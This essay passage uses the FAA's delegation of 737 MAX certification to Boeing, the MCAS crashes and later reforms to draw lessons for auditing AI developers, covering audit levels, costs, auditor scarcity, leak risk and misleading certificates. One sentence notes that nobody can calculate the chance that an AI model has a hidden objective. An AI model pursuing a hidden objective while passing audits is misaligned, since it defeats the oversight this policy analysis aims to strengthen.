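The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do some of that work for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021) gives practical reasons for this. The FAA's certification service had about 1,350 staff to oversee roughly 1,600 manufacturers, and the office that mainly oversaw Boeing's airliners had about 40. The FAA says delegating routine work lets its own staff concentrate on new technology and the tasks that matter most for safety.

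The 737 MAX included new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing changed the software's design in March 2016. That September, the FAA delegated certification of the flight control computer, including MCAS, to Boeing. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. False readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

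The FAA was free to examine Boeing's work and could reverse a delegate's decision at any time. Yet it didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, according to HSToday's summary of a government audit. The audit also found that Boeing's system did not ensure that the employees acting for the FAA were independent enough. A right to look deeper is of little use if the regulator doesn't know there is anything to look for, so the trigger for deeper checks shouldn't depend only on what the company chooses to emphasise.

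Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure replied in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that two crashes of a compliant aircraft in under five months showed that the regulatory system itself was flawed. An AI developer could likewise pass a compliance audit with an unsafe system if its framework requires too little.

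Congress had recently been trying to get the FAA to delegate more. A law enacted on October 5, 2018, 24 days before the first crash, required the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions in a manufacturer's approved manual. The FAA could limit the delegation only if an inspection or investigation after the handover showed that safety required it. The law came too late to affect the MAX's approval the year before, but it meant the regulator had to find a problem before it could take work back. Congress repealed the clause in December 2020, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*.

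The 2020 law used several of the designs in the first table. Its duty to investigate requires a manufacturer planning a significant change to an existing airliner to assess what could fail, assume realistic pilot reaction times, and give the FAA its data and assumptions. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information, including anything they discover later, or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The FAA now approves each employee who acts on its behalf, and supervisors may not harass or threaten those employees.

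The law also forbids either side to stop these employees and FAA staff from talking to each other. An AI audit law could copy this rule, which would reassure employees worried by OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak.

Congress limited publication much more than access in the main review of Boeing's delegated authority. A majority of the 24-member expert panel could vote to enter the company's premises, interview its employees and read unredacted records. Members from outside the federal government had to sign nondisclosure agreements. Boeing could mark a document as a trade secret, but marking it did not determine whether the law protected it. The FAA had to publish the report, including any dissenting views, within five days of receiving it. In February 2024, the panel reported that Boeing's managers and its other employees viewed the company's safety culture very differently. It could hardly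 have learned this from the managers alone.

Other parts of the law were weaker. It requires the FAA to audit each delegated organisation only once every seven years, although the FAA can audit them more often. Less than seven years passed between Boeing's application for the MAX and the plane's first fatal crash.

More recently, the FAA has tied Boeing's authority to its performance. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for new 737 MAXs, and in 2022 it did the same for 787s. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of these aircraft in alternate weeks. After eight months of comparable results, the agency returned the job to Boeing in July 2026 (FAA, 2026). The comparison gives the FAA a much better reason to trust Boeing than a promise to improve would have. Boeing could predict which weeks were the FAA's, but because it worked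 on many aircraft at once, it would have struggled to take care only with the ones the FAA would certify.

The comparison covers only whether each finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. We can learn little from it about the design process that produced MCAS, because a perfectly built MAX would have had the same software. Similarly, a regulator could trust an AI developer to confirm that each released model is the one it tested, while still examining the tests itself.

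Several differences make delegation safer in aviation than in AI. An airliner's design changes slowly, engineers can often calculate a part's failure rate, and investigators can usually find out why an aircraft crashed. A developer can change an AI model overnight, and nobody knows how to calculate the chance that it has a hidden objective. Boeing's delegates also formally acted for a regulator that could ground the aircraft, whereas a developer's safety staff normally act only for their employer.

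### The case for lighter scrutiny

Deep audits cost more than small companies can easily afford. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and an audit at either of the top two levels several million dollars a year. A $500,000 audit equals about 13 minutes of revenue for a developer that brings in $20 billion a year, but 5% of annual revenue for one that brings in $10 million, before counting staff time. Requiring the same audit of both would help the larger company keep smaller rivals out of the market.

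This is a good reason to make scrutiny depend on risk, though revenue is a poor measure of it. Brundage and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that the most demanding near-term audits could apply to companies that have produced a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. That rule would spare a small company building on older technology, but not a well-funded start-up that had no sales yet.

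Auditors are also scarce. Suppose there are 100 qualified people, an AAL-2 audit takes ten of them six months, and an AAL-1 audit takes four of them one month. They could complete 20 AAL-2 audits a year or 300 AAL-1 audits. If hundreds of companies posed similar risks, the lighter audits might well do more good, because they would catch glaring problems at many more companies. But the 100 auditors could examine the few leading developers closely and still have time for quick checks elsewhere.

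Leaks are a real danger too. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already stolen AI research secrets from at least two leading developers. The added risk from auditors depends on what they can see. If 500 employees can already read a developer's test logs, six auditors add about 1% to the number of people who could leak them. If only 20 employees can access the model's weights, the same six auditors add 30%. A developer therefore has a much better reason to keep auditors from copying the weights than to keep them from reading the logs.

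More money and more auditors won't prevent false confidence. Suppose a developer passes an AAL-1 audit and advertises its model as "independently audited". A hospital that would otherwise have tested the model itself might decide not to, and its patients could then be worse off than if there had been no audit. This is more an argument against pass-or-fail certificates than against audits. A useful certificate would state the assurance level, the date, which models the auditor examined and what the auditor took on trust. Many customers won't read these details, but a hospital that learns from them that the auditor tested the model without the hospital's patient-records software will know that it still has to test the two together.
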